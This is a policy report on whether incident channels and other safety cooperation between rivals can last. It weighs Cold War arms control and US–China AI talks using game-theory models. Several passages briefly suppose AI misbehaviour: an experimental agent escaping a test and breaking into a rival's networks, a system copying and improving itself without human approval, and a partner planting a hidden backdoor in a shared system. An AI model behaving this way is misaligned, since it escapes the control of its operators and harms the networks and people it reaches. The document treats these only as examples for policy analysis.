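# Can limited safety cooperation between rival powers last?

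## What limited safety cooperation is and how to tell whether it lasts

Two governments that compete over a technology can still promise to warn each other of accidents with it. The United States and China made such a promise in September 2026, when their presidents agreed on a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI), according to a White House fact sheet quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Both countries kept racing to build the most capable systems. No court can hold either country to the promise, and either can stop answering whenever it likes. Can such a promise last if each side keeps it only while doing so serves its own strategic goals?

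In this report, limited safety cooperation means a joint measure between rivals that lowers the risk of accident or misunderstanding without otherwise restricting their competition. The rivals still spy on each other, arm against each other and impose sanctions. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their first hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and then spent decades enlarging and improving their nuclear arsenals.

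### Types of measure

The measures differ most usefully in what they ask of a state.

A communication line requires each side only to keep the equipment working and staff it with someone who can reach a decision-maker. The 1963 hotline is the standard example. An incident channel is a narrower kind of line, which named offices on each side use to warn the other side of a dangerous event.

A notification is a message telling the other side that an event has happened or is about to happen. A duty to notify is more demanding than a hotline because the state must share specific information by a deadline, rather than choosing when to communicate. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' warning before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including in tests.

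Rules of conduct restrict what the two sides' forces may do when they meet. For example, the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 barred American and Soviet captains from aiming their guns at each other's ships in mock attacks.

Exchanges of data cover standing facts instead of single events. India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear installations every January under an agreement not to attack them. A softer kind of exchange covers methods. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected Washington and Beijing to swap best practices for testing advanced AI models before release.

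Limits on forces require a state to go without weapons it could have. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Such limits are a borderline case of limited safety cooperation, because they restrain the competition as well as making it safer. They are still useful to consider because they show what happens when a safety measure requires states to give up a lot.

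Political scientists call this quality depth, meaning how far an agreement makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. The list above runs only roughly from shallow to deep, because a cap set higher than either side planned to build is shallow even in a major treaty, and an exchange of data about a secret programme can be very deep.

### Conditions for keeping a measure

Cooperation is conditional when a state keeps to a measure only while some condition holds. The state might have any of three conditions in mind, and people who argue about whether rivals can cooperate often misunderstand each other because they mean different ones.

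The simplest condition is the rival's compliance with the measure itself. India hands over its list so long as Pakistan hands over one too.

A state may also look at the rival's conduct on other issues. Making cooperation on one issue depend on behaviour on another is called linkage, and the AI talks show how easily states can usually do this. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Washington kept chip export controls out of its proposal. Yet an analysis from Fudan University, citing Reuters, noted that the two sides' trade negotiators were the main coordinators of the AI agenda, and predicted that the talks would lean towards export controls. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the Chinese account of a November summit in Shenzhen included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, even though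 China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against new American technology curbs that same week.

Cooperation can also end over relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival. A government can find a measure useful, and its rival honest, and still drop the measure because the rival benefits more from it or because the government has a new lead that it would rather exploit. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official whom VOA quoted after the September summit, said that the United States was ahead in AI and that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. He said this belief complicates any talks on cooperation.

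A rival can do more about some of these conditions than others. A state that has broken a measure can start complying again. A state that faces linkage can restore the measure by making a concession on another issue, if it can accept that concession. But if the balance of advantage has shifted, good behaviour won't restore it unless the rival agrees to be weaker. A government's stated reason for stopping is poor evidence of which condition failed, because accusing the rival of cheating sounds better in public than admitting that it no longer needs the measure.

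### Four outcomes

"Lasting" can mean several things, so it helps to fix the possible outcomes. Take an incident channel some years after its signature.

- **In use:** the two offices exchange messages, run tests and pick up when the other side calls.
- **In force but unused:** the agreement stands, and events occur that call for a message, but nobody sends one or nobody answers.
- **Suspended:** one side has declared a halt, while the agreement formally remains in being.
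- **Ended:** a side has withdrawn, or the term has run out with no renewal.

A measure can move between these states, and a suspended channel may well come back, so a verdict needs a date. A measure that ends has not necessarily failed, since two governments may replace a crude measure with a better one. Measures that are "in force but unused" are hard to judge. If no messages are sent on a line, there may have been no accident, or one side may have had an accident and hidden it, and outsiders can't tell which. Routine test messages help because they show at least that someone is still staffing the line.

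Survival alone is also weak evidence. Keeping a measure requires almost no sacrifice in calm years, so sturdy and flimsy arrangements both survive them. Suppose an observer thinks a channel is equally likely to be sturdy or flimsy, and that both kinds survive any calm year, but a sturdy channel has a 90% chance of surviving a serious crisis and a flimsy one has a 30% chance. (These numbers are made up, as are all the payoffs in later worked examples.) After ten calm years, the observer's estimate that the channel is sturdy is still 50%. If the channel then survives one serious crisis, the estimate rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%.

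The kind of crisis a channel has survived also matters. Surviving a trade war gives some evidence about whether the two governments link safety cooperation to other disputes, but almost none about how either would react if it discovered that the other had concealed an accident.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Most writers start with a simple problem in game theory to explain how self-interested rivals could keep any promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two robbers in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

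Here the two players are governments. A government cooperates by reporting its own accidents. It defects by breaking or quietly ignoring the measure while the other side keeps it, hiding its own accidents while still receiving the rival's warnings. Four letters stand for what one government gets. T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting alone, R (reward) for cooperation by both, P (punishment) for defection by both, and S (the "sucker's payoff") for cooperating alone, which here means exposing its own failures and learning nothing in return. The dilemma arises whenever T > R > P > S. The numbers below come from *Repeated Games*, a chapter of an online textbook.

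| Payoff to one government | Rival reports | Rival hides |
|---|---|---|
| It reports | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| It hides | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Each power does better by hiding whatever its rival does, scoring 5 instead of 3 if the rival reports and 1 instead of 0 if the rival hides. So both hide and score 1 each, though both would have scored 3 if they had reported.

### Repeated play

Governments deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that hides an accident this year may get no warnings next year. Whether that threat deters the state depends on how much it cares about next year. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures this. In the formulation of Hamilton College's *Game Theory*, a payoff of x that arrives t periods from now is worth δ^t times x today. If δ is 0.6, a payoff of 3 is worth 1.8 now if it arrives in one year and 1.08 if it arrives in two.

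Suppose each side keeps the measure until the first breach and then never cooperates again. A government deciding whether to cheat then compares the payoffs over time from cheating with those from keeping the measure.

Keeping the measure for good yields R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ).

Breaking it now yields T once and P ever after, or T + δP/(1 − δ).

Keeping is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiply both sides by (1 − δ) and this becomes R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Collect the terms in δ, and the condition is

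δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the payoffs in the table, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A government with δ at 0.6 gets a discounted average of 3 per period if it keeps the measure and 2.6 if it breaks it, so it keeps it. With δ at 0.3, the averages are 3 and 3.8, so it cheats. Above the threshold the measure is self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps it because doing so is in its interest, without an outside authority to compel it.

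The threshold rises with the temptation to cheat. If T rises from 5 to 9, as might happen when one concealed breakthrough could decide the contest, the threshold rises to 0.75. If T falls to R, the threshold falls to zero, because nobody gains by cheating and the measure needs no threat to sustain it. Slow detection also raises the threshold. If the victim discovers the breach only after two periods, the cheat collects T twice, the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, and δ must reach about 0.71. Slow detection is a real worry for accident warnings, where a side cheats by saying nothing.

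Under permanent retaliation, one false alarm would end the arrangement for ever. Tit for tat is a milder rule, under which a player cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, the second against entrants who had studied the results of the first. The chapter *Repeated Games* rates tit for tat as the sturdier rule when players sometimes misread each other, but its forgiveness makes cheating more tempting. A government that cheats once and then cooperates again gets 5 and then 0, where it could have had 3 and 3. Cheating brings no gain only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so δ must be at least two thirds.

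δ can also stand for the chance that the game continues, a reading that is more useful for treaties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the mathematics is much the same as when δ stands for impatience. The two factors can also be multiplied together. A government that values next year at 0.9 of this year, but sees only an even chance that the arrangement will outlive the next election on the other side, has an effective δ of 0.45. That is below the threshold, even though the government is patient and does not oppose the measure.

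In theory, a known last round is worse still. Both sides defect in that round because they have no future cooperation to lose. Expecting this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, people playing long games of fixed length behave much as they do in open-ended ones until the last few rounds. A treaty with an expiry date is therefore not doomed from the start, though its final years deserve watching.

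This model shows that cooperation between selfish rivals is possible, but not that it will happen. If two governments always defect, each is also giving the best reply to the other, however much they value the future. The simple version covers only one of the three conditions, the rival's compliance. It contains a single issue, which leaves no room for linkage. It also assumes that each player cares only about its own payoff and that the payoffs never change, whereas in a contest for power this year's winner may face very different payoffs next year.

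The disagreement is about those gaps. One view is that shared danger keeps limited safety cooperation going, because an accident that could ruin both sides makes P so bad that neither wants to be without the measure. A second view is that strategic goals override it, and that a state will drop or weaken any measure that gets in the way of an advantage over its rival. A third view is that whether cooperation lasts depends on the measure's design, because what the measure covers, how easily each side can check it and how often they use it determine whether cheating is worthwhile.

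## The view that shared danger keeps it going

A group of scholars met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1960 to look for another way to control the arms race, after American and Soviet talks on nuclear testing and surprise attack had failed. Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard, and his colleague Morton Halperin set out the group's ideas in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) credits the two men with what became the classical Cold War logic for arms control.

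This view starts from the claim, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), that "our military relation with potential enemies is not one of pure conflict and opposition." Two enemies can both lose a war, including one that neither wanted, so they share an interest in avoiding it. They also share an interest in keeping down the costs and risks of the arms race, and in limiting the violence if war comes anyway.

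The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991) why Schelling and Halperin's argument sounded strange at the time. In the 1950s, most people who cared about disarmament thought it would either follow better relations between the superpowers or bring them about. Schelling and Halperin claimed that the two sides had reasons to cooperate while they were still hostile, even in military policy, where most people assumed the conflict was sharpest. They argued that good arms control and good military strategy had substantially the same aims.

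If shared danger keeps cooperation going, a safety measure should survive bad relations. A government that keeps a hotline as a favour to its rival will cut it when the two fall out, but one that keeps it for its own protection will need it most then.

### Cooperation without trust

Schelling had already made the case in his 1960 essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, which *Daedalus* reprinted in 2005. "This common interest does not depend on trust and good faith," he wrote. He suspected that rivals would struggle to reach a real understanding unless both could admit to thorough distrust, because pretending to trust each other would obscure what they had in common. He noted that ancient despots who hated each other still calmed their relations by exchanging hostages and drinking wine from the same glass.

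He was thinking mainly of a war that starts because each side fears that the other is about to attack. This is an extreme case of what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. If striking first gives a large advantage, a peaceful government that thinks war is likely may attack because it expects to be attacked if it waits. Its rival sees the preparations and reasons the same way. The strategist Herman Kahn believed that the United States could minimize nuclear risk by making the best choices about its own forces. Some of his colleagues answered that choices that look rational to a superpower protecting itself could push its enemy towards a war that neither wanted.

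A warning can keep an accident from leading to war. In an article that Air & Space Forces Magazine reprinted, Schelling (1960) wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An explosion at a missile base harms a neighboring country only if its leaders mistake it for the start of an attack. If they learn in time that it was an accident, they can decide not to go to war.

Schelling wanted the two sides to agree in advance who would contact whom at such moments. Each should also work out how it would reassure the other after a false alarm, and what evidence it would itself demand. Each should have people close enough to check, since nobody can recruit and brief inspectors in the middle of a crisis. In another 1960 paper, *Arms Control*, he proposed a standing force of observers whom each side would invite to watch its own behaviour and report home at once.

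A government planning an attack would also telephone to say that the strange radar signals were an accident, so its rival needs some means of checking the message, which the observers provide. On this view, cooperation doesn't require either side to trust the other's goodwill, but it does require each to be able to believe such messages.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose one power has an incident that its rival can see but can't explain, such as an experimental AI agent getting out of a test and breaking into the rival's computer networks. If the incident stays unexplained, it leads to a clash with probability 0.10. If the power responsible warns its rival, the probability falls to 0.02. A clash does each side 100 units of harm.

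Without a warning, each side's expected loss is 0.10 × 100 = 10. A warning lowers it to 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the reporter and the rival can each expect to lose 8 less.

Warning also harms the reporter, if only by causing embarrassment and revealing a few technical details. If that harm is 3, the reporter comes out 8 − 3 = 5 ahead by warning, even if the rival has never sent a warning and never will. The reporter therefore has reason to warn without a promise in return or a threat of retaliation.

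Suppose the reporter's loss from warning rises to 12, perhaps because an honest account of the incident would reveal how the system works. A side that warns alone then nets 8 − 12 = −4. If both sides warn, and each has one incident per period, each saves 8 from its own warning and 8 from its rival's but loses 12, for a net gain of 4. A side that stays silent while its rival warns saves 8 and loses nothing.

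| Payoff to one side per period, compared with silence by both | Warning costs 3 | Warning costs 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Both warn (R) | 13 | 4 |
| It stays silent, the rival warns (T) | 8 | 8 |
| Neither warns (P) | 0 | 0 |
| It warns, the rival stays silent (S) | 5 | −4 |

When a warning requires little sacrifice, there is no prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by warning whatever the other does. A warning that requires more sacrifice does create one, with payoffs ordered 8 > 4 > 0 > −4. Cooperation then depends on reciprocity, and under permanent retaliation it can last only if the discount factor is at least (8 − 4)/(8 − 0) = 0.5.

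For any cost c between 8 and 16, the threshold is (c − 8)/8. It is 0.25 when a warning costs 10 and 0.75 when it costs 14. At 16, the two sides gain nothing from warning each other, however patient they are.

Shared danger alone can sustain warnings that place little burden on the sender. As that burden grows, shared danger provides less of the incentive, and the threat of losing the rival's warnings must provide more. A graver danger makes more burdensome warnings worth sending for their own sake. If a clash would do 200 units of harm instead of 100, each warning prevents 16 units, which justifies a burden of 12 even if the rival sends nothing in return. People who hold this view about catastrophic risks are relying on that effect, whether or not they quantify it.

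Warnings are less worth sending when the rival doubts them. Suppose the rival believes only a quarter of the warnings it gets and ignores the rest. The probability of a clash then falls only to 0.08, and a warning saves 2, which is less than the 3 lost by sending even the less burdensome kind.

In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. Early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). An accidental Soviet detonation would have endangered Americans too, so the United States gained from sharing the design even if it got nothing in return.

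Governments gave up more by pausing nuclear tests, since they had to forgo better weapons. When Schelling wrote his essay, both superpowers had paused their tests with no treaty and no right of inspection. He thought this was partly because each side expected the other to resume if it did. He called such restraint "tentative, temporary, qualified, and conditional", and added that a signed agreement might be no better. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The United States followed within the month.

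### The argument applied to AI

Bucknall and his co-authors, most of them at Western universities and research institutes, give several reasons why rivals cooperate on strategic technology. Rivals may want to manage risks that no state can manage alone, make each other's behaviour more predictable, or share the cost of projects that neither could afford alone. A state that leads in a technology may also give some of it away to make itself safer. The paper suggests that a state could likewise share techniques for reducing the risk that an AI system copies and improves itself without human approval, if sharing them lowered the risk for everyone and revealed nothing sensitive.

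Most of the paper concerns the risks of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues consider four that could arise from any joint work on AI safety. The work could push forward the most advanced AI capabilities in general, including harmful ones. It could help the rival in particular to catch up or pull ahead. It could expose other sensitive information. It could also give a partner with bad intentions an opening to do damage, for instance by planting a hidden way into a shared system. The researchers then rate four kinds of work.

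| Area | Advances AI capabilities generally | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

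Verification means using technical methods to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. It scores well because the two sides can limit the checks to facts they have agreed to disclose. However, an inspector checking those facts might also see other sensitive details, including the hardware and security systems in a data centre. A partner might also build a flaw into the tools that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues think that developing the tools in public, and paying outsiders to find flaws, would reduce that danger.

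Protocols are written procedures and best practices. They mostly record what both sides already know, so this area gets the lowest rating on every count. However, governments and companies have sometimes influenced standards to their own advantage.

Shared infrastructure does worse. Computers that two countries buy for safety research can also train harmful systems, and either partner can tamper with them.

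Cooperating on evaluations, which test what a model can do, can help a rival get more from its own models, because testers need techniques for drawing out a model's best performance to find out whether it is dangerous. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks also draw on knowledge that states guard closely. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier places to start, but they don't rule out the other two.

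An incident channel is closest to the paper's category of protocols, which includes incident standards. These standards consist of a common definition of an AI incident and rules on how serious an incident must be before someone has to report it, what the report should contain and who should receive it. Agreeing on those rules carries little risk, but sending an accurate report of a real failure may carry more because it could reveal secrets. The "minimal" rating for protocols doesn't cover that risk.

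The four criteria all concern the downsides of cooperation, and Bucknall and colleagues deliberately left the benefits for later work. Their ratings therefore help to locate the 3s and the 12s, but provide no evidence that Washington and Beijing both believe in the 8.

Some former American officials argue from self-interest more bluntly. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on an Asia Society event with Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing. Chu defended the planned AI talks as "self-preservation from a national security standpoint." She said talking shows Americans where China is going with AI and where it is failing. She asked whether the United States wanted to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it."

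Like Schelling's argument, Chu's doesn't require trust. But much of the benefit she described goes to the listener and harms the speaker. Chinese officials who hear that Americans value the talks for revealing Chinese weaknesses have good reason to say less in them, and each honest report becomes riskier. Her argument explains why both governments might keep attending meetings much better than it explains why either would report an accident.

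In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen has "nothing to do with competition", according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Under that understanding, no major military operation should start without human involvement. His claim is plausible because a government that wants its own generals in charge of its own forces gives up little by agreeing, and would want the same thing even if its rival refused. Safety would be harder to keep separate from competition if a measure required either side to give up an advantage.

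### Whether both sides see the danger

Everything so far assumes that both governments believe the danger is real and threatens them. In the year of Schelling and Halperin's book, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool (1961) observed in *On Escalation and Deterrence* that people discussing arms control "often assumed" a common interest in stability. Schelling himself said it was an unanswered question whether the Russians were at all inclined to take part, beyond what they already did tacitly.

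The result changes if the governments disagree about how bad a clash would be. Suppose one government puts its loss from a clash at only 30. A warning then saves it 0.08 × 30 = 2.4, which is less than even the low warning cost of 3, so it sends none. Its more fearful rival still puts the loss at 100 and gains 5 by warning, so the relaxed government receives warnings without sending any. The rival can threaten to stop, but stopping would mean giving up warnings that protect itself. When a warning costs 12, the relaxed government would lose 7.2 each period even if both sides always warned, so no discount factor can sustain the arrangement.

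A government might have good reason to be relaxed. Jervis found it hard to name even one inadvertent war, meaning one in which both sides, just after it began, would have preferred to return to peace. States mostly fight over territory, dominance and other political aims. If inadvertent wars are that rare, the 0.10 in the example could be far too high for most incidents. But past wars are a poor guide to the risk from weapons that could destroy both sides, and there have been close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. By Jervis's account, the shootdown convinced President Kennedy that the crisis was too dangerous to let continue.

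A government may also believe the danger is real and still want to keep some of it, because fear that a small clash could grow into a large one helps stop rivals from starting small ones. Schelling and Halperin conceded that agreements which make a local war less likely to spread might make local war itself more likely, though they thought this could be a reasonable trade-off. Jervis concluded more generally that arms control is self-limiting at some distant point, because leaders who felt entirely safe in a crisis would take bolder risks. In the example, a government that values its rival's nervousness at 6 counts only 2 of the 8 as a gain, so it withholds even the warning that is easy to give.

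Jervis also noted that the superpowers made unprecedented progress on arms control just as the Soviet Union was liberalising under Mikhail Gorbachev. He credited those internal changes more than technical ingenuity or shifts in the balance of power. Nuclear war would have been just as ruinous under Leonid Brezhnev, so shared danger can't have been enough to produce the later agreements. It may have been enough for some earlier, less demanding ones. The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement predate Gorbachev, which is roughly the pattern the worked example predicts.

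Even when two rivals share an interest, a particular measure may serve it only briefly. Schelling warned that a satellite that gives both sides reassuring notice of an attack may a year later help one of them aim its missiles. He also worried about narrow measures, and limited safety cooperation is narrow by design. He thought that biases towards each side tend to cancel out in a large package, whereas a single small measure may favour one side so plainly that relative gains outweigh the joint benefit.

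The best sign of a shared danger from AI followed the April 2026 release of Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities from the American company Anthropic. Chow reported that concern about AI risks then rose at high levels in both countries. But two governments can fear the same technology for different reasons. If both fear an accident, such as an AI system escaping its operators' control, a warning from either side protects both. If each mainly fears what the other will do with AI on purpose, an incident channel does little to reduce that danger, because nobody sends a warning before a deliberate attack.

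Bessent's remarks in November contained some of each. He wanted humans in charge of military decisions on both sides. He also called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said that people were using them in cyberattacks. He said the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead.

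## The view that strategic goals override it

People who think strategic goals override safety cooperation start from the worry that a rival might gain more from it. They accept that rivals share dangers, but expect a state to tolerate some of that danger rather than strengthen a rival that may later turn against it. Bessent, for instance, argues that the lead of American laboratories protects the United States. If so, American officials could still see a warning that makes both countries safer as against their interests, because China might benefit more.

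The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the classic statement of this worry in 1979. He wrote that when two insecure states could both gain from cooperating, each has to ask "Who will gain more?" If the gains are split two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other.

### Relative gains

The political scientist Joseph Grieco made Waltz's passage central to *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Scholars such as Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane had used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to argue that selfish states can cooperate without anyone to enforce their promises. Grieco objected that the states in their models look only at their own payoffs. He expected a real state to refuse or abandon an arrangement, even one that brought it large gains, if its partners were gaining more.

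He called such states "defensive positionalists". Some states want to get ahead of everyone else, but he thought all states fear falling behind, so even a peaceful government can behave this way. Waltz had likewise blamed each state's uncertainty about what the other will want later, without needing to assume that either was aggressive.

The accident-warning example can include this worry if each government subtracts k times its rival's payoff from its own. A government with k = 0 cares only about its own payoff, and one with k = 1 cares only about the difference between the two. Sending the burdensome warning lowers the sender's payoff by 12 and raises each side's payoff by 8.

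| What happens | Own payoff | Rival's payoff | Value to a government with concern k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both warn | 4 | 4 | 4 − 4k |
| It stays silent, the rival warns | 8 | −4 | 8 + 4k |
| Neither warns | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It warns, the rival stays silent | −4 | 8 | −4 − 8k |

As k rises, mutual warning becomes less valuable and cheating becomes more so, because the cheat now also counts the rival's loss as a gain. Putting these values into the condition for keeping a measure, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), gives

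δ ≥ (4 + 8k)/(8 + 4k).

| k | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor needed | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.91 | 1 |

A government that cares half as much about its rival's payoff as about its own must therefore be very patient to keep the measure. At k = 1, no amount of patience is enough, because equal gains cancel out.

A government may withhold even the easy warning, which costs 3. Sending it leaves the sender 5 better off and the rival 8 better off, so without reciprocity a government sends it only if 5 − 8k is positive, which requires k to be below 0.625. Above that, the government withholds a warning that would have made it safer. Reciprocity can still lead it to send the warning. At k = 0.8, an exchange of easy warnings holds if the discount factor is at least 0.35, while an exchange of burdensome ones needs at least 0.93.

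Grieco's own formula is slightly different and more favorable to cooperation. He multiplied k by the gap between the two payoffs, so a state that gains 4 while its rival gains 4 counts the full 4. A coefficient of 1 in his formula has the same effect on the thresholds as 0.5 in the table, and however large the coefficient gets, a patient enough state can still keep a balanced bargain. His formula also treats disaster more realistically. Under the simpler rule, a government with k = 1 would count a clash in which each side lost 100 as no loss at all, which is hard to believe of any government.

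Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, thought Grieco had paid too little attention to what happens if states don't cooperate. A state may loathe that an ally will profit more from an alliance, he wrote, but it will still join if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy. He also pointed out that Grieco's formula contradicts Grieco's prose. If a state expects to gain 25 and its partner 60, with k at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state cooperates even though its partner gains more than twice as much. The formula seems more believable than the prose.

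### The replies of Snidal and Powell

Snidal (1991) granted in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that relative gains impede cooperation between two states. But he found that they matter much less if the situation wasn't a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, which fits the difference between the easy and the burdensome warning. They also matter less when more than two states compete.

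To see why, suppose there are five equal powers, each of which subtracts k times the average payoff of the other four from its own. If two of them exchange burdensome warnings, each of the two gains 4, while its four rivals gain an average of 1. Even at k = 1, each keeps a net gain of 3, and the exchange holds at a discount factor of 0.67, whereas two rivals on their own would need 1. A state that refuses to cooperate for fear of one competitor therefore misses a chance to pull ahead of the others. But the United States and China mostly measure themselves against each other in AI, so this reply helps them least there, where they most need it.

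Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces the concern with relative gains to the threat of force. The states in his model care only about their own payoffs, but a rival that gains more today may be able to use force tomorrow. Cooperation breaks down if the losses from fighting would be low enough to make it a real option, because the gap in gains then matters. If fighting would be ruinous, the rival can't do much with its extra gain, so a state can ignore it. On this account k depends on the situation and can change even if the governments and their aims stay the same.

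Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated the issue in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other important reasons for states to care about relative gains. Snidal gave another proof that this concern shrinks as the number of states grows, which he said didn't depend on the assumptions Grieco objected to.

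Grieco and his opponents disagree less than they seem to about rivals with nuclear weapons. Charles Lipson, whom Grieco also criticized, expected relative gains to matter in security relationships but not elsewhere. Grieco suggested military dealings between East and West as a demanding test of his opponents' theory. Hotlines and accident notices between armed rivals are a test of that kind, so if they last, they count heavily against a strong version of Grieco's view.

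### How much two AI powers would mind the gap

Whether a small gain now turns into a large one later probably matters most. In the spring of 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers had almost no interest in formal talks with China on governing AI. He said they saw "a winner-takes-all race". On this theory, the first country to build artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, will pull ahead of everyone else because the system will keep improving itself. Any help to a rival could then decide the race, so k should be close to 1.

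Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the same institution, said the Chinese see several races instead of one, and that their priority is using AI in factories, robots and the rest of the economy. If that view is right, Chinese progress in robotics does little to reduce an American lead in the largest models, and k can be low.

But the American k depends on what Americans believe about China. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described people in the United States who can't believe that China isn't also pursuing general intelligence, and who wonder whether its talk of applications hides a secret programme. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, thought China was behind because it lacked computing power, not by choice. China would find it hard to prove that it has no secret programme.

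A close race also raises k. A warning can't change which rival leads when the gap is large, but it might when they are level. Chris McGuire's remark that China is close enough to believe it can catch up suggests that neither side thinks the gap is large.

However, the content of a warning can keep k low. If Washington tells Beijing that an AI agent has escaped and which networks it has entered, China can protect those networks but learns little about building a better model. It would learn more about that from an account of how the agent escaped. Powell's reasoning suggests that a government should worry about its rival's gain only to the extent that the rival can turn it into power, and better-protected hospitals would add little to China's power.

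The two governments may not be equally worried. If k is 0.5 in Washington and 0.1 in Beijing, an exchange of burdensome warnings would require a discount factor of at least 0.8 from the Americans and 0.57 from the Chinese. The arrangement lasts only if both governments meet their own thresholds, so whether it lasts depends on the more worried one.

States have sometimes paid to close such gaps. Grieco pointed to the plan for a Nordic economic union in the late 1960s, which attracted Norway partly because Sweden offered most of the capital for a development bank that would support Norwegian industry. The obvious thing for Washington and Beijing to trade is access to advanced chips, but the United States kept that access out of its proposal for an incident channel.

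### Colin Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray made a more sweeping argument in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), claiming that arms control had never worked because it never could. Hostility between two states creates the need to control their weapons, but it also makes them unwilling to give up weapons they may need against each other. If they become friends, they can easily reach an agreement, but by then they have little need for one. Gray called this the arms control paradox and concluded that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant."

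*On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (Payne, 2020), a tribute to Gray by a close colleague, describes the hope Gray was attacking. Many supporters of the nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow hoped the talks would teach Soviet leaders to think about nuclear weapons as Americans did, and would in time make the two countries less hostile. Gray thought centuries of different history stood in the way. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, also came to believe that politics determined whether arms control succeeded far more than arms control shaped politics.

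Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, updates Gray's case and adds a complaint about compliance. She argues that the United States follows both the letter and the "spirit" of treaties, while its adversaries "simply ignore them when they are inconvenient" and use them to hold back American programmes. One of her examples is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Many Americans expected Moscow to stop building offensive missiles if the United States went without defences, but Moscow then expanded its warhead arsenal dramatically.

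If Dodge is right about the pattern, it shows that states benefit from cheating when nobody responds. But the theory's remedy is to stop cooperating with a cheat, and the pattern would be just as consistent with the United States having been too slow to do so as with the claim that hostile states can't cooperate.

Her historical cases also include the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war, and the limits on nuclear testing. Unlike a hotline, these agreements required states to give up weapons, tests or war. The superpowers agreed to their first hotline while they were still enemies.

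A defender of Gray could answer that the hotline was unimportant. This reply risks making the paradox impossible to refute, because any agreement between hostile states could be called unimportant. The test of importance therefore has to be something other than the fact that the two sides agreed, such as whether leaders used the line when they had reason to fear a war.

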